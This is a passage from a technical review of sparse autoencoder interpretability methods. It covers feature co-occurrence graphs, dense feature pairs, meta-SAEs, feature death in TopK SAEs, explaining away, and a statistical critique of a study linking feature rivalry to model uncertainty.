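The maps also differ in real dictionaries. For an SAE on the vision model DINO, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.28 between how often two features fire together and how similar their directions are, so either one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) describes a supervised dictionary in which features of the same concept fire together more than features of different concepts do,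 yet point in nearly perpendicular directions.

The maps agree much better when the two features come from different SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, the similarity of their directions accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the features activated. This is probably because the sparsity rule only discourages similar features from firing together when they are in the same SAE, where they would be doing much the same job.

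### Building a co-occurrence graph

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in a project from a summer 2024 research programme, turned the second map into a graph:

1. Run the SAE on a large sample of text and record which features fire on each token. For GPT-2 Small, they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise.
2. Count the tokens on which each pair of features fires together, and convert the counts to Jaccard scores.
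3. Draw a link between every pair, weighted by its score.
4. Delete the weakest links, raising the cut-off until no connected group has more than 200 features.
5. Treat each remaining group of two or more as a cluster.
6. Find text that activates a cluster, and use PCA to plot its features' joint activations.

In Gemma 2 2B, many features fired on the token that marks the start of a text. This linked them all together, so the team had to exclude such tokens.

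Whether two features count as occurring together also depends on the span of text chosen. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds separate graphs of a textbook for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Two features active on the same token help reconstruct the same activation, but two that are active in the same chapter may be related only by subject.

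### Compositional and ambiguous clusters

In some of the clusters that Clarke and colleagues found, the features seem to work in combination. One cluster in Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. A central feature (the hub) is always active, and others (the spokes) respond to "one of", "some of" or "all of". The relative strengths of the spokes track quantities in between. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, and "almost all of" when it is weaker.

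One cluster in GPT-2 Small has a hub feature linked to a feature for each day of the week. The hub looks like a second "Tuesday" feature when examined alone, but examining the whole cluster shows that it fires alongside any day's feature when the token has no space before it. An evaluator who labelled the hub from its strongest examples would therefore get it wrong. Another GPT-2 cluster, made up of five features, seems to track how far a character is into the last part of a web address, though Clarke and colleagues hadn't yet tested how accurately.

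Other clusters form around ambiguous words. Five features in GPT-2 Small distinguish between uses of "how" in questions ("How did you guys meet?"), for degree ("how difficult this issue is") and for manner. Clear cases mostly activate the features for one use. Phrases like "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activate several, perhaps because the model hasn't disambiguated the word.

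A similar cluster in Gemma fires on possessive apostrophes and appears to separate named people, people in general and objects. This interpretation is less certain because in one of the three groups, all eight listed examples have an apostrophe after a final "s", and six concern legal parties such as plaintiffs or sellers. Grammar or genre could also explain the feature.

The team found these cases by looking through clusters for interpretable ones, so the cases don't show how common such clusters are. Gemma's clusters were generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's.

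A missing link is also weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated. In Gemma's first layer, features for the words "two" to "ten" form a cluster without "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe for number words and found that the feature closest to the probe's direction was the "one" feature, which rarely fires with the others. They suspect absorption, which would remove the link between a general feature and a more specific feature.

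Clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAEs got wider, perhaps because wide SAEs have more room for composed features. The "of" cluster also had sharper categories in an SAE with an L0 of 22 than in one with an L0 of about 80. Some clusters may therefore reflect the SAE's size and sparsity more than how the model organises concepts. Context also affects which features activate. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features the noun activated, so the features for a phrase aren't simply those of its words combined.

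### Feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for hierarchies within a single dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on vectors representing whole abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers, so two features co-occur when they fire on the same abstract. They divided each pair's co-occurrence count by one feature's firing frequency and discarded values below 0.1. They then built a maximum spanning tree from the remaining values, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop. Each link points from the more frequent feature to the rarer one, which produces families with a general parent and more specific children. To find smaller families, they removed the parents and repeated the process.

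In the smallest astronomy SAE, the median family had six features, and parents fired with their children 11 times as often as the children fired with one another. In the largest computer science SAE, the ratio was only 1.2. O'Neill and colleagues take high ratios as a sign of hierarchy, but the ratio doesn't seem to correct for firing rates. A parent that fires 11 times as often as its children would score about 11 even if all the features fired independently. A better test would compare the ratio with the one expected from firing rates alone.

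### Larger-scale geometry

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether the two maps agree at a coarser scale. They used a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 16,000 features and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. Clustering by φ into two groups separated features for code and mathematics from features for ordinary English. Clustering into three groups also separated English features for dialogue and short messages from those for scientific papers.

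Features in the same group tended to point in similar directions, even though the groups were formed without information about direction. A classifier predicted a feature's group from its decoder direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. The overlap between the groups and clusters based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above chance.

These numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how closely the maps agree. With thousands of features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. The result is compatible with the weak correlation in DINO, since two features that both concern code won't necessarily fire on the same token.

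Li and colleagues also searched SAE features for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", but found mostly noise. Clear parallelograms appeared in the model's activations for known word pairs after the team used linear discriminant analysis to remove irrelevant dimensions such as word length. This method chooses dimensions that make labelled groups as distinct as possible, so some improvement was inevitable. The result is better evidence about the model's activations than about its SAE features.

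At the largest scale, the decoder directions are spread unevenly. Their variance along successive principal components falls roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers, and Li and colleagues don't know why. The slope is −0.47 at layer 12, compared with about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24.

### Dense features and their opposites

Smith and colleagues penalised dense features (those that fire on more than about 10% of tokens). *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of them represent information the model needs almost all the time.

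Dense features usually come in opposing pairs. Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so a variable that can be 2 on one token and −3 on another needs two features, d and −d. The first fires at 2 and the second at 3, never both at once. To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each feature an antipodality score:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

where e and d are encoder and decoder directions. Two exact opposites score (−1)(−1) = 1. Two duplicates would also score 1, but the team found no duplicates. Most features active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

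Dorrell derived the optimal solution for one such variable, which is one feature if the variable is sparse and two features pointing in opposite directions if it is dense. The pairs disappear with AbsoluteTopK, which allows negative activations, so the pairing comes from the activation rule, even if the variable comes from the model. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with two-sided features and found that the two sides had opposing causal effects but rarely had opposite meanings that a judge could name.

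To test whether dense features are artefacts of training, Sun and colleagues removed the space they span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. Removing the space of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect. This shows that the dense features come from a particular part of the activations, but not that the model uses it. For that, the team looked at what individual features do:

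- **Position.** Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, mostly in early layers.
- **Word class.** Some in early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in".
- **Next letter.** At layer 25, about 20% of dense features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter.
- **Confidence.** Removing one direction at layer 25 changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over next tokens) far more than removing random features did. The effect shrank when the team held the scale of the model's final normalisation fixed, which suggests how the direction works.
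- **Current topic.** In middle layers, the two sides of some pairs follow different ideas within a text, and the ideas change from text to text.

In one text, a pair in the last group separated facts about a casino from the search for its buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering along such pairs moved the model's continuation towards the matching idea. For the 11 most steerable pairs, a language-model judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Some of this gap is expected, because a continuation shares its subject with the text it continues. But if the interpretation is right, a single fixed label will describe these features badly, and they will get low interpretability scores even though the model uses them.

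The entropy and steering experiments are the strongest evidence that some dense features matter, because they change the model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Removing all dense features with a penalty therefore seems unwise, as does assuming that each one has a function.

### Meta-SAEs

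Two decoder directions may be similar because they share a component. Researchers can look for such components with a meta-SAE, a small second SAE like the one in Levinson's penalty. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 features on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using about four meta-features for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, "German", electricity and words starting with "E". The direction for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less helpfully, Californian cities.

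A language model given only descriptions of a feature's active meta-features identified the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the meta-features describe them incompletely. The results also don't show that the model being studied computes "Einstein" from those parts, because the meta-SAE is trained only on the decoder directions, not on activations from the running model.

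The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width, and replacing them with their nearest matches from that SAE made reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that many features in wide SAEs combine features from narrower ones. Other features are new. When Leask and colleagues added features one at a time from the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature one, those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every existing feature tended to improve reconstruction. More similar ones tended to make it worse, because they duplicated information that existing features already supplied. One of the new features represented the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the smaller SAE. Both findings are evidence against a single correct width at which the dictionary is complete and its features indivisible.

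### How the encoder changes the map

An ordinary encoder scores every feature against the whole input at once. Leaving out offsets, a matching pursuit SAE, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced, starts with r = x and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the feature j with the largest dot product d_j · r.
2. Set its activation to that dot product.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution, so that r becomes r − (d_j · r)d_j.

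If three features have directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, 1), their dot products with the input x = (4, 1) are 4, 3.8 and 1. A TopK encoder with k = 2 and these directions as its rows would activate features 1 and 2 and reconstruct x as (7.04, 2.28), which is far too long. Training would have to change the encoder or move the two directions apart. Matching pursuit selects feature 1 first and subtracts its contribution, leaving (0, 1). The dot products are now 0, 0.6 and 1, so it selects feature 3 next and reconstructs x exactly. Feature 2 stays inactive because that first subtraction removed most of x's component along d₂.

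After each step, what remains is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so features similar to it have little left to explain. The dictionary can therefore contain very similar directions as long as they don't fire together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measures this with the Babel score:

μ(r) = max over sets S of r features, and features j outside S, of Σ_{i∈S} |d_i · d_j|

Here, r is now the size of the set. With r = 1, the toy dictionary has a Babel score of 0.8 because of features 1 and 2, but the pair that actually fires, 1 and 3, scores 0. Likewise, on several vision models and a small language model, the full dictionaries of trained matching pursuit SAEs had higher Babel scores than those of ordinary SAEs, but the features that fired together had lower scores.

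The same paper shows how much a map can depend on the SAE. Its synthetic data has 11 parent concepts, three of which have three children each. Parents are perpendicular to their children, and the experimenters set the cosine similarity between siblings. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs kept some of the similarity between siblings but absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption but made siblings point away from each other. Matching pursuit SAEs recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships when the cosine similarity between siblings was 0 or 0.3. At 0.9, they kept parents separate from children but lost the similarity between siblings.

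The comparison somewhat favours matching pursuit, because it could keep adding features until it had explained almost the whole input, while the others had to average 1.36 active features. Matching pursuit's poor scores on the larger SynthSAEBench also suggest that success on a 20-concept hierarchy may not carry over to larger benchmarks.

A loss can produce a similar pattern without changing how the encoder scores features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) penalises similar directions only when both features fire on the same input, whereas OrtSAE penalises them whether or not they do. In a dictionary trained with the *Beyond SAEs* penalty, different directions for co-active features would not be evidence that the model itself separates those concepts.

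## Measuring rivalry between features

In the previous section's small example, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" features had a correlation of −0.25. They never fired on the same token because no token was both days. Neither feature suppressed the other, so they were not rivals.

Researchers describe three different things as competition between features. Features in a TopK SAE compete for a limited number of active slots. Features with overlapping directions compete to explain the same part of an activation. Two features' activations may also be negatively correlated across inputs, which is what "rivalry" means in this section. A study from May 2026 argues that rivalry reveals when a language model is uncertain, so it matters whether negative correlations reflect competition.

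### Competition for TopK slots

In a TopK SAE, a few features can take the k slots on almost every input while others never get one. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many of these cases to the average activation. With identical settings, the paper's SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

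Suppose one entry of the activation vector is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature whose encoder weight on that entry is 0.01 gets +10 from it every time, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The rest of the input typically adds or subtracts only about 1, so the first feature is always on and the second is always off. In general, a feature's encoder output before training is

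w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. Only the second term depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. They derive two death rates for an untrained SAE:

share of features with no positive output ≈ Φ(−C/γ)

share of features that never reach the top k ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs, and t_k is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability k/M. With k = 64, M = 8,192 and γ = 8, the formulas give rates of 30% and 97%, so competition for slots causes most of the deaths. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first rate and 0.89 with the second.

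Training revives some dead features. In synthetic tests at γ = 20, features that had lost the competition for slots became active again within about 200,000 steps, as the winners' outputs shrank. Features whose outputs were negative on every input recovered more slowly, and only as the SAE's offset learned the average activation. The auxiliary loss that normally revives dead features didn't speed up this slower recovery, because it gives no training signal to features with negative outputs. When γ was 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

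Centring the SAE, by starting its offset at the average activation, avoids the problem. On ESM3, a protein model, centring cut the share of features that were dead before training from 83% to almost zero. A centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192 features. Centring was not enough for the genome model Evo1, where four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Only features aligned with those four could become active, and 73% of features were still dead before training. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated these dead features.

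Overlapping directions can also go with mass feature death. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, built data from 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time, and gave every direction a shared component. When the overlap was high, TopK left more than 95% of its dictionary dead. Their own objective left about 41% dead:

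L(x) = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ_i w_i f_i(x) + λ₂‖f(x)‖²

The weight w_i is small for features that are often active and large for those that are rarely active. This weighting could itself create monopolies, since a feature that is rarely active early in training would get the largest penalty and disappear. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore start with equal weights and phase in the differences later. They trained every method without an auxiliary loss, which puts TopK at a disadvantage because it normally relies on one. The shared component may also have given the data a large average activation, in which case centring might have helped.

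Correlations are a poor way to detect competition between features. A dead feature's activation is zero on every input, so its correlation with other features is undefined, and correlations therefore miss the most one-sided competition. Among live features, limiting how many can be active at once has little effect on the average correlation. If exactly k of M equally common features are active on every input, the average correlation between their on-off patterns is −1/(M − 1), or about −0.00006 for 16,384 features.

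### Explaining away

Two features with overlapping directions can both respond to the same part of an activation, even if only one underlying feature is present. Good inference should use the rest of the activation to decide between them. Statisticians call this explaining away, because evidence for one cause makes the other less likely.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* illustrates rivalry with a wet lawn. There is a 10% chance that it is raining and, independently, a 10% chance that a sprinkler is running. Either adds 2 to the wetness of the lawn, and rain also adds 3 to the wetness of the roof. Both measurements are noisy. Suppose the lawn reads 2. A roof reading of 1.5 is halfway between dry and wet, so it favours neither cause, while a reading of 3 suggests rain.

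| Method | Rain, roof at 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof at 1.5 | Rain, roof at 3 | Sprinkler, roof at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| BeFOND | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Best one-projection encoder | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The wet roof makes the sprinkler much less likely, although the lawn hasn't changed. The sprinkler's direction is (2, 0), and its dot product with the measurements is 4 in both cases, so an encoder row pointing that way would give the same output for both. Tilting the row helps, as the last line of the table shows, but the paper proves that no function of a single dot product can give the exact probability when the feature's direction partly overlaps another's. This limit applies to ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and to BatchTopK with its fixed threshold. The proof doesn't cover TopK, because each feature's activity depends on all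 the other outputs. But TopK can still select two features that explain the same thing, as the previous section's comparison with matching pursuit showed.

BeFOND, the encoder-free method in the same paper, does subtract it. At each round of inference, the evidence for feature i falls by

Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) r_j

where r_j is the current estimate of the probability that feature j is present (this leaves out a scaling for noise). Features with positive overlap suppress each other, and features with negative overlap support each other.

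Suppression improved BeFOND's match with the true directions (MCC) in an ablation on synthetic data, with 4,096 learned features in 256 dimensions. The MCC was 0.28 without any interactions between features and 0.69 with suppression. With only the supporting interactions, it was again 0.28, and almost every feature was active. The ablation used one seed.

It is less clear that explaining away determines which methods handle overlap well in general. Reducing the same data from 512 dimensions to 256 increases the overlap, and it lowered MCC from 0.69 to 0.49 for BatchTopK and from 0.74 to 0.56 for JumpReLU. MCC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 for matching pursuit, which subtracts each feature's contribution in turn. That small drop fits the theory, but the drop was just as small for L1 SAEs, which use an ordinary encoder (0.60 to 0.58), and MCC fell from 0.72 to 0.47 for another method that refines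 its estimates over several rounds. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

Explaining away doesn't imply a negative correlation across inputs either. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so their overall covariance is zero. That covariance is the sum of the average covariance that remains once the measurements are known and the covariance between the two inferred probabilities. Explaining away makes the first term negative, so the second must be positive. In the table, for example, a wet lawn with an uninformative roof raises both probabilities from 0.10 to 0.29. Features that tracked these probabilities perfectly would be positively correlated, even though they represent competing explanations of the same evidence.

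### How negative a correlation can be

Suppose feature i is on for a fraction p of inputs, feature j for a fraction q, and they are never on together. Code "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. The average of their product is 0, so their covariance is 0 − pq. Their variances are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

r_min = −√( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) )

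No pair with these firing rates can have a lower correlation, provided p + q is at most 1. (Above that, the features must sometimes fire together.) For two features with the same firing rate, the floor is:

| Firing rate of both features | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.010 |
| 5% | −0.053 |
| 10% | −0.11 |
| 30% | −0.43 |
| 50% | −1 |

"Monday" and "Tuesday" each fired on 20% of tokens, so their correlation of −0.25 was the lowest possible. Two features that each fire on 5% of inputs would look almost unrelated even if they never fired together, because their correlation would be only about −0.05.

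Real activations also vary in strength, which brings the floor closer to zero. If a feature's activations have mean m and standard deviation s when it is on, 1 − p in the formula becomes 1 − p + s²/m². For two features that each fire 30% of the time, with s = m/2, the floor rises from −0.43 to −0.32.

The training objective therefore limits how much rivalry we can measure. A feature's average firing rate is L0 divided by the dictionary's width. With an L0 of 71 and 16,384 features, this is 0.43%, and the lowest possible correlation between two features that fire at that rate is −0.004. Doubling L0 or halving the width would roughly double the magnitude of this limit, even if the language model stayed the same. Strongly negative correlations can come only from features that fire often on the chosen inputs.

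Some of these will be the opposing pairs described in the previous section, which an SAE with two-sided features can replace with one feature each. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of features that made measurable use of both signs ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the model, the part of the model and the SAE's width, though some of these features may combine unrelated content. A single two-sided feature could also be used to control the model in both directions, whereas a pair of opposite one-sided features could not. So even a very negative correlation between features with opposite directions doesn't show that the pair can be used this way.

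### The Feature Rivalry study

*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) proposes that an uncertain model activates several candidate concepts, which then suppress one another. If so, negative correlations between features should be stronger on questions the model is unsure about.

The study used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and questions from PopQA, a dataset of short factual questions. For each of 2,000 questions, the model gave 20 answers at temperature 1. The study then calculated the entropy of the answers' first words, scaled so that 0 means all 20 were the same and 1 means all were different:

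H = −(1 / ln 20) Σ_w p(w) ln p(w)

It took 200 questions with H above 0.7 as the ambiguous group and 200 with H below 0.5 as the unambiguous group. The second cutoff is loose, because a question whose 20 answers are split evenly among four first words has an H of 0.46 and so counts as unambiguous.

The next steps measured rivalry in each group, at every second layer from 0 to 24:

1. Run each question through the model and encode the activation at its last token with a Gemma Scope SAE of 16,384 features and an L0 of about 71.
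2. Keep the features whose average activation over the group's questions is above 0.01, and sample 300 of them.
3. Calculate the correlation across questions between every pair of these features.
4. Take the 5th percentile of the correlations as the rivalry score. A lower score means stronger rivalry.

Harshavardhan compared the two groups' full sets of correlations with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values from one set tend to be lower than values from the other. Rivalry was significantly stronger for ambiguous questions at layers 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵), but not at any of the other 11 layers.

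### Does uncertainty explain the difference?

The p-values are too small because the test treats every correlation as an independent observation. Three hundred features give 44,850 pairs, but each feature appears in 299 of them, and all the pairs come from the same 200 questions. One unusual feature can therefore shift hundreds of correlations, and a handful of unusual questions can shift thousands.

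Even at face value, the differences are tiny. Assuming both groups had the full 300 features, a random pair from the ambiguous group has a lower correlation than a random pair from the other group about 52% of the time at layer 0 and 50.8% of the time at layer 12. The test also covers the whole range of correlations, so the shift may not come from the strongly negative pairs that count as rivals. The rivalry score would be negative even without any rivalry, because with 200 questions the correlation between two unrelated features has a standard deviation of about 0.07. For features that fire often, that would put the 5th percentile around −0.12 by chance.

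Using one dataset for both groups is better than comparing two datasets because it keeps the general style of question constant, though not the type. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, built the questions from 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, with a fixed template for each. Models did much better on some relationships than others, and usually better when the subject was well known. Harshavardhan says the low-entropy questions include capitals of major countries, while the high-entropy ones include directors of rare films and composers of little-known works.

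The floor on correlations shows how this could produce the result. Suppose one feature fires only on questions about directors and another only on questions about composers, so they never fire together. Their correlation is −0.53 if these questions make up 40% and 30% of the ambiguous group, and −0.11 if each type makes up 10% of the unambiguous group. Rivalry then looks almost five times as strong in the ambiguous group, although the features respond only to the subject of the question.

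Low entropy may not mean the model knows the answer, either. When a relationship has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" for a question about colour. A model that always guesses "red" would have an entropy of zero.

The layer 0 result fits an explanation based on question type particularly well. Lieberum and colleagues number layers from zero, so layer 0 is the first full block. Their SAEs for the main activation vector take it from the end of the block, after attention and the feedforward layer. By then, attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, can already have carried words such as "director" to the last token. Harshavardhan takes the result to mean that uncertainty appears before the model has applied any attention. But if the study had given the SAE activations from before the first block, all prompts ending in the same token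 would have had identical activations, with no variation to correlate.

Two other mismatches could have affected the firing rates. The study's equation for feature activations uses a plain ReLU, whereas Gemma Scope SAEs apply a learned threshold to each feature. If the code followed the equation, it counted weak outputs that the SAE would have set to zero. The SAEs were also trained on the base model, whereas the study used the instruction-tuned one. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs transfer fairly well, so this is probably the smaller problem.

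### Steering between rivals

Correlations can't show whether rival features affect the model's answers, so Harshavardhan also steered the model at layer 10. For each of the 20 most rivalrous pairs there, the steering direction was the difference between the two decoder directions, scaled to length 1:

v = (d_A − d_B) / ‖d_A − d_B‖

The study added 5, 10 or 20 times this vector at the last token of 50 ambiguous questions and counted how often the output changed. At strength 5, the output changed 20% of the time, compared with 14% for a random direction, a difference of three questions in 50. The rivalry direction changed more outputs than the random one for 15 of the 20 pairs at strength 5 and for 14 at strength 10. Its advantage was smaller at strength 20.

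Harshavardhan chose layer 10 because it had the largest gap between the groups' rivalry scores. This is an odd choice, since only layers 0 and 12 had significant results, and the experiment doesn't follow up on them.

If rivalry and random directions were equally effective, 15 or more wins out of 20 would happen about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share features or questions are not. The evidence for an effect is therefore modest.

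A larger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate rivalry. The baseline was the average of ten random directions, rescaled to length 1, which is equivalent to a single random direction. Most random directions have little to do with how the model's activations vary, whereas decoder directions are trained to reconstruct those activations. The difference between almost any two decoder directions might therefore change more outputs than a random vector would. A fairer baseline would use pairs of features that fire as often as the rivals but aren't negatively correlated.

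An appendix to the study gives another reason for doubt, because a more negative correlation didn't go with a clearly larger steering effect among the 20 pairs. All 20 were extreme pairs, so a relationship might be hard to see, but the result doesn't support the idea that rivalry causes the effect. Steering might also change the output without switching it from one candidate answer to the other. Showing such a switch would require identifying an answer associated with each feature and testing whether steering towards the feature makes that answer more likely.

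### A rivalry score for one question

The last experiment tried to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. A correlation needs many questions, so it couldn't be used to score a single one. Harshavardhan instead took up to 50 of the most active features at layer 10 for each question, calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of their decoder directions, and used the 5th percentile as the score. On the 400 questions, this score predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top next token, a standard measure of confidence.

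An AUC of 0.689 is well above chance for 400 questions, so the score carries some information about correctness. But it measures the angles between features that are active together, and rival features tend not to be. Harshavardhan acknowledges that the score is only a proxy. Negatively correlated features, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", can still have similar directions.

The score doesn't measure explaining away either, because features in BeFOND compete when their directions overlap positively, while this score depends on the most negative cosines. A low score might mean some active features partly cancel one another, or that the question activates a different kind of feature.

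The choice of questions probably helped as well. The study left out questions with middling entropy, which makes correct and incorrect answers easier to separate with any score related to question type or popularity. It would be useful to know the AUC from question type and popularity alone, and whether adding the rivalry score to the model's own confidence improves the prediction. If it doesn't, the score has little practical use, since the model's confidence is more accurate and doesn't require an SAE.

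### A control with matched firing rates

A better test of the original idea would compare the same features in both groups and remove differences in firing rate and question type:

1. Pair each ambiguous question with an unambiguous one that has the same relationship and a subject of similar popularity. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, so there are many more candidates than the 2,000 in the study.
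2. Apply the SAE's own thresholds and keep only features that fire on at least 20% of the questions in each group. Where a feature's firing rates differ between the groups, drop questions in matched pairs until they are close.
3. For each pair of features, calculate the correlation r between their on-off patterns and divide it by the size of the floor, |r_min|. A result of 0 means that the features are uncorrelated, and −1 means that they overlap as little as their firing rates allow.
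4. Average the results in each group and calculate the gap between the groups.
5. Swap the "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" labels at random within the matched pairs of questions, and recalculate the gap. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a gap at least as large as the real one.

Dividing by the floor removes the false difference in the director and composer example, because both groups then score −1. The minimum firing rate is necessary because rare features often look like perfect rivals by chance. Two unrelated features that each fire on 10 of 200 questions have about a 59% chance of never firing together. If each fires on 40, the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

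Shuffling whole questions corrects the p-values because every repeat keeps the same dependence between pairs of features. With 13 layers, the significance threshold should be about 0.004 rather than 0.05, so 1,000 repeats are only just enough. Any steering experiment should then use a layer that passed this test and questions that were not used to choose the feature pairs.

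## Sorting features into quadrants by two measurements

In quadrant analysis, an evaluator labels each feature high or low on each of two measurements, then counts the features in each of the four resulting groups. This identifies the features that do well on one measurement and badly on the other, whereas a rank correlation only summarises how closely the two measurements agree.

### The procedure

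1. Choose two measurements that could disagree, such as how readable a feature is and how well it steers, or how important it is and how reliably it returns across seeds.
2. Set a cut-off for each measurement before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to end up with the cut-offs that give the most striking table.
3. Count the four groups.
4. Compare the counts with chance. If n_A of N features are high on measurement A and n_B are high on measurement B, unrelated measurements would put about n_A·n_B/N features in the group that is high on both.

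For 1,000 features and two unrelated measurements, the expected counts are:

| Cut-offs | High on both | High on A only | High on B only | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Top 10% of each | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |

If readability and usefulness for steering are unrelated, an average of ten features in a dictionary of 1,000 will be in the top 10% on both. Finding only ten is therefore not evidence that the two qualities conflict. Random variation would usually give between 4 and 16, so a count of 20 would be good evidence of a positive relationship, even though it is only 2% of the dictionary.

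Discarding features beforehand can make unrelated measurements look related. Suppose A and B are unrelated in the full dictionary, and the evaluator uses median cuts and drops the 250 features that are low on both as uninteresting. Every remaining feature that is low on A is now high on B, while only half of those high on A are, so the two measurements look negatively correlated.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

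*SAEs Are Good for Steering* has the closest thing to a quadrant plot in this literature. It compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens the feature makes the model produce. Both of its scores start with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens the direction favours most.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the team gives the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raises the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature. They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

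P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in P caused by the intervention. For a token near the top of the ranking, this is almost the same as its increase in probability.

The team scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most had a high score on one measure and nearly zero on the other, or were low on both. Three features from the 2B model show the difference, with cut-offs of 0.1:

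| | Low output score | High output score |
|---|---|---|
| **High input score** | "primary", layer 8 (0.82 and almost 0) | "contact", layer 18 (0.87 and 0.22) |
| **Low input score** | Many middle-layer features | "hair", layer 22 (0 and 0.81) |

Steering with "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Steering strongly with "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The "contact" feature has high input and output scores, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses". Features with high input scores generally promoted words that often appear next to their top token, so the best group for steering has high output scores and low input scores.

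A feature with a low input score can still detect something. The "hair" feature must activate on something, perhaps on words that often come before "hair", but those words aren't on its list. Both scores also depend on the logit lens giving a sensible list, which is least likely in early and middle layers. A useful middle-layer feature could score low on both just because its list is poor.

The scarcity of features high on both scores could also come from pooling the layers. Input scores are high in early layers and output scores are high in late ones. Suppose 80 of 100 early features are high on input and 5 are high on output, and the numbers are reversed for 100 late features. If the scores are unrelated within each layer, 4 features in each will be high on both, or 8 in total. But the pooled table has 85 features high on each score out of 200, so the chance formula predicts about 36. The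 two scores would look strongly opposed even though they are unrelated within each layer. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the chance counts within each layer and adding them up.

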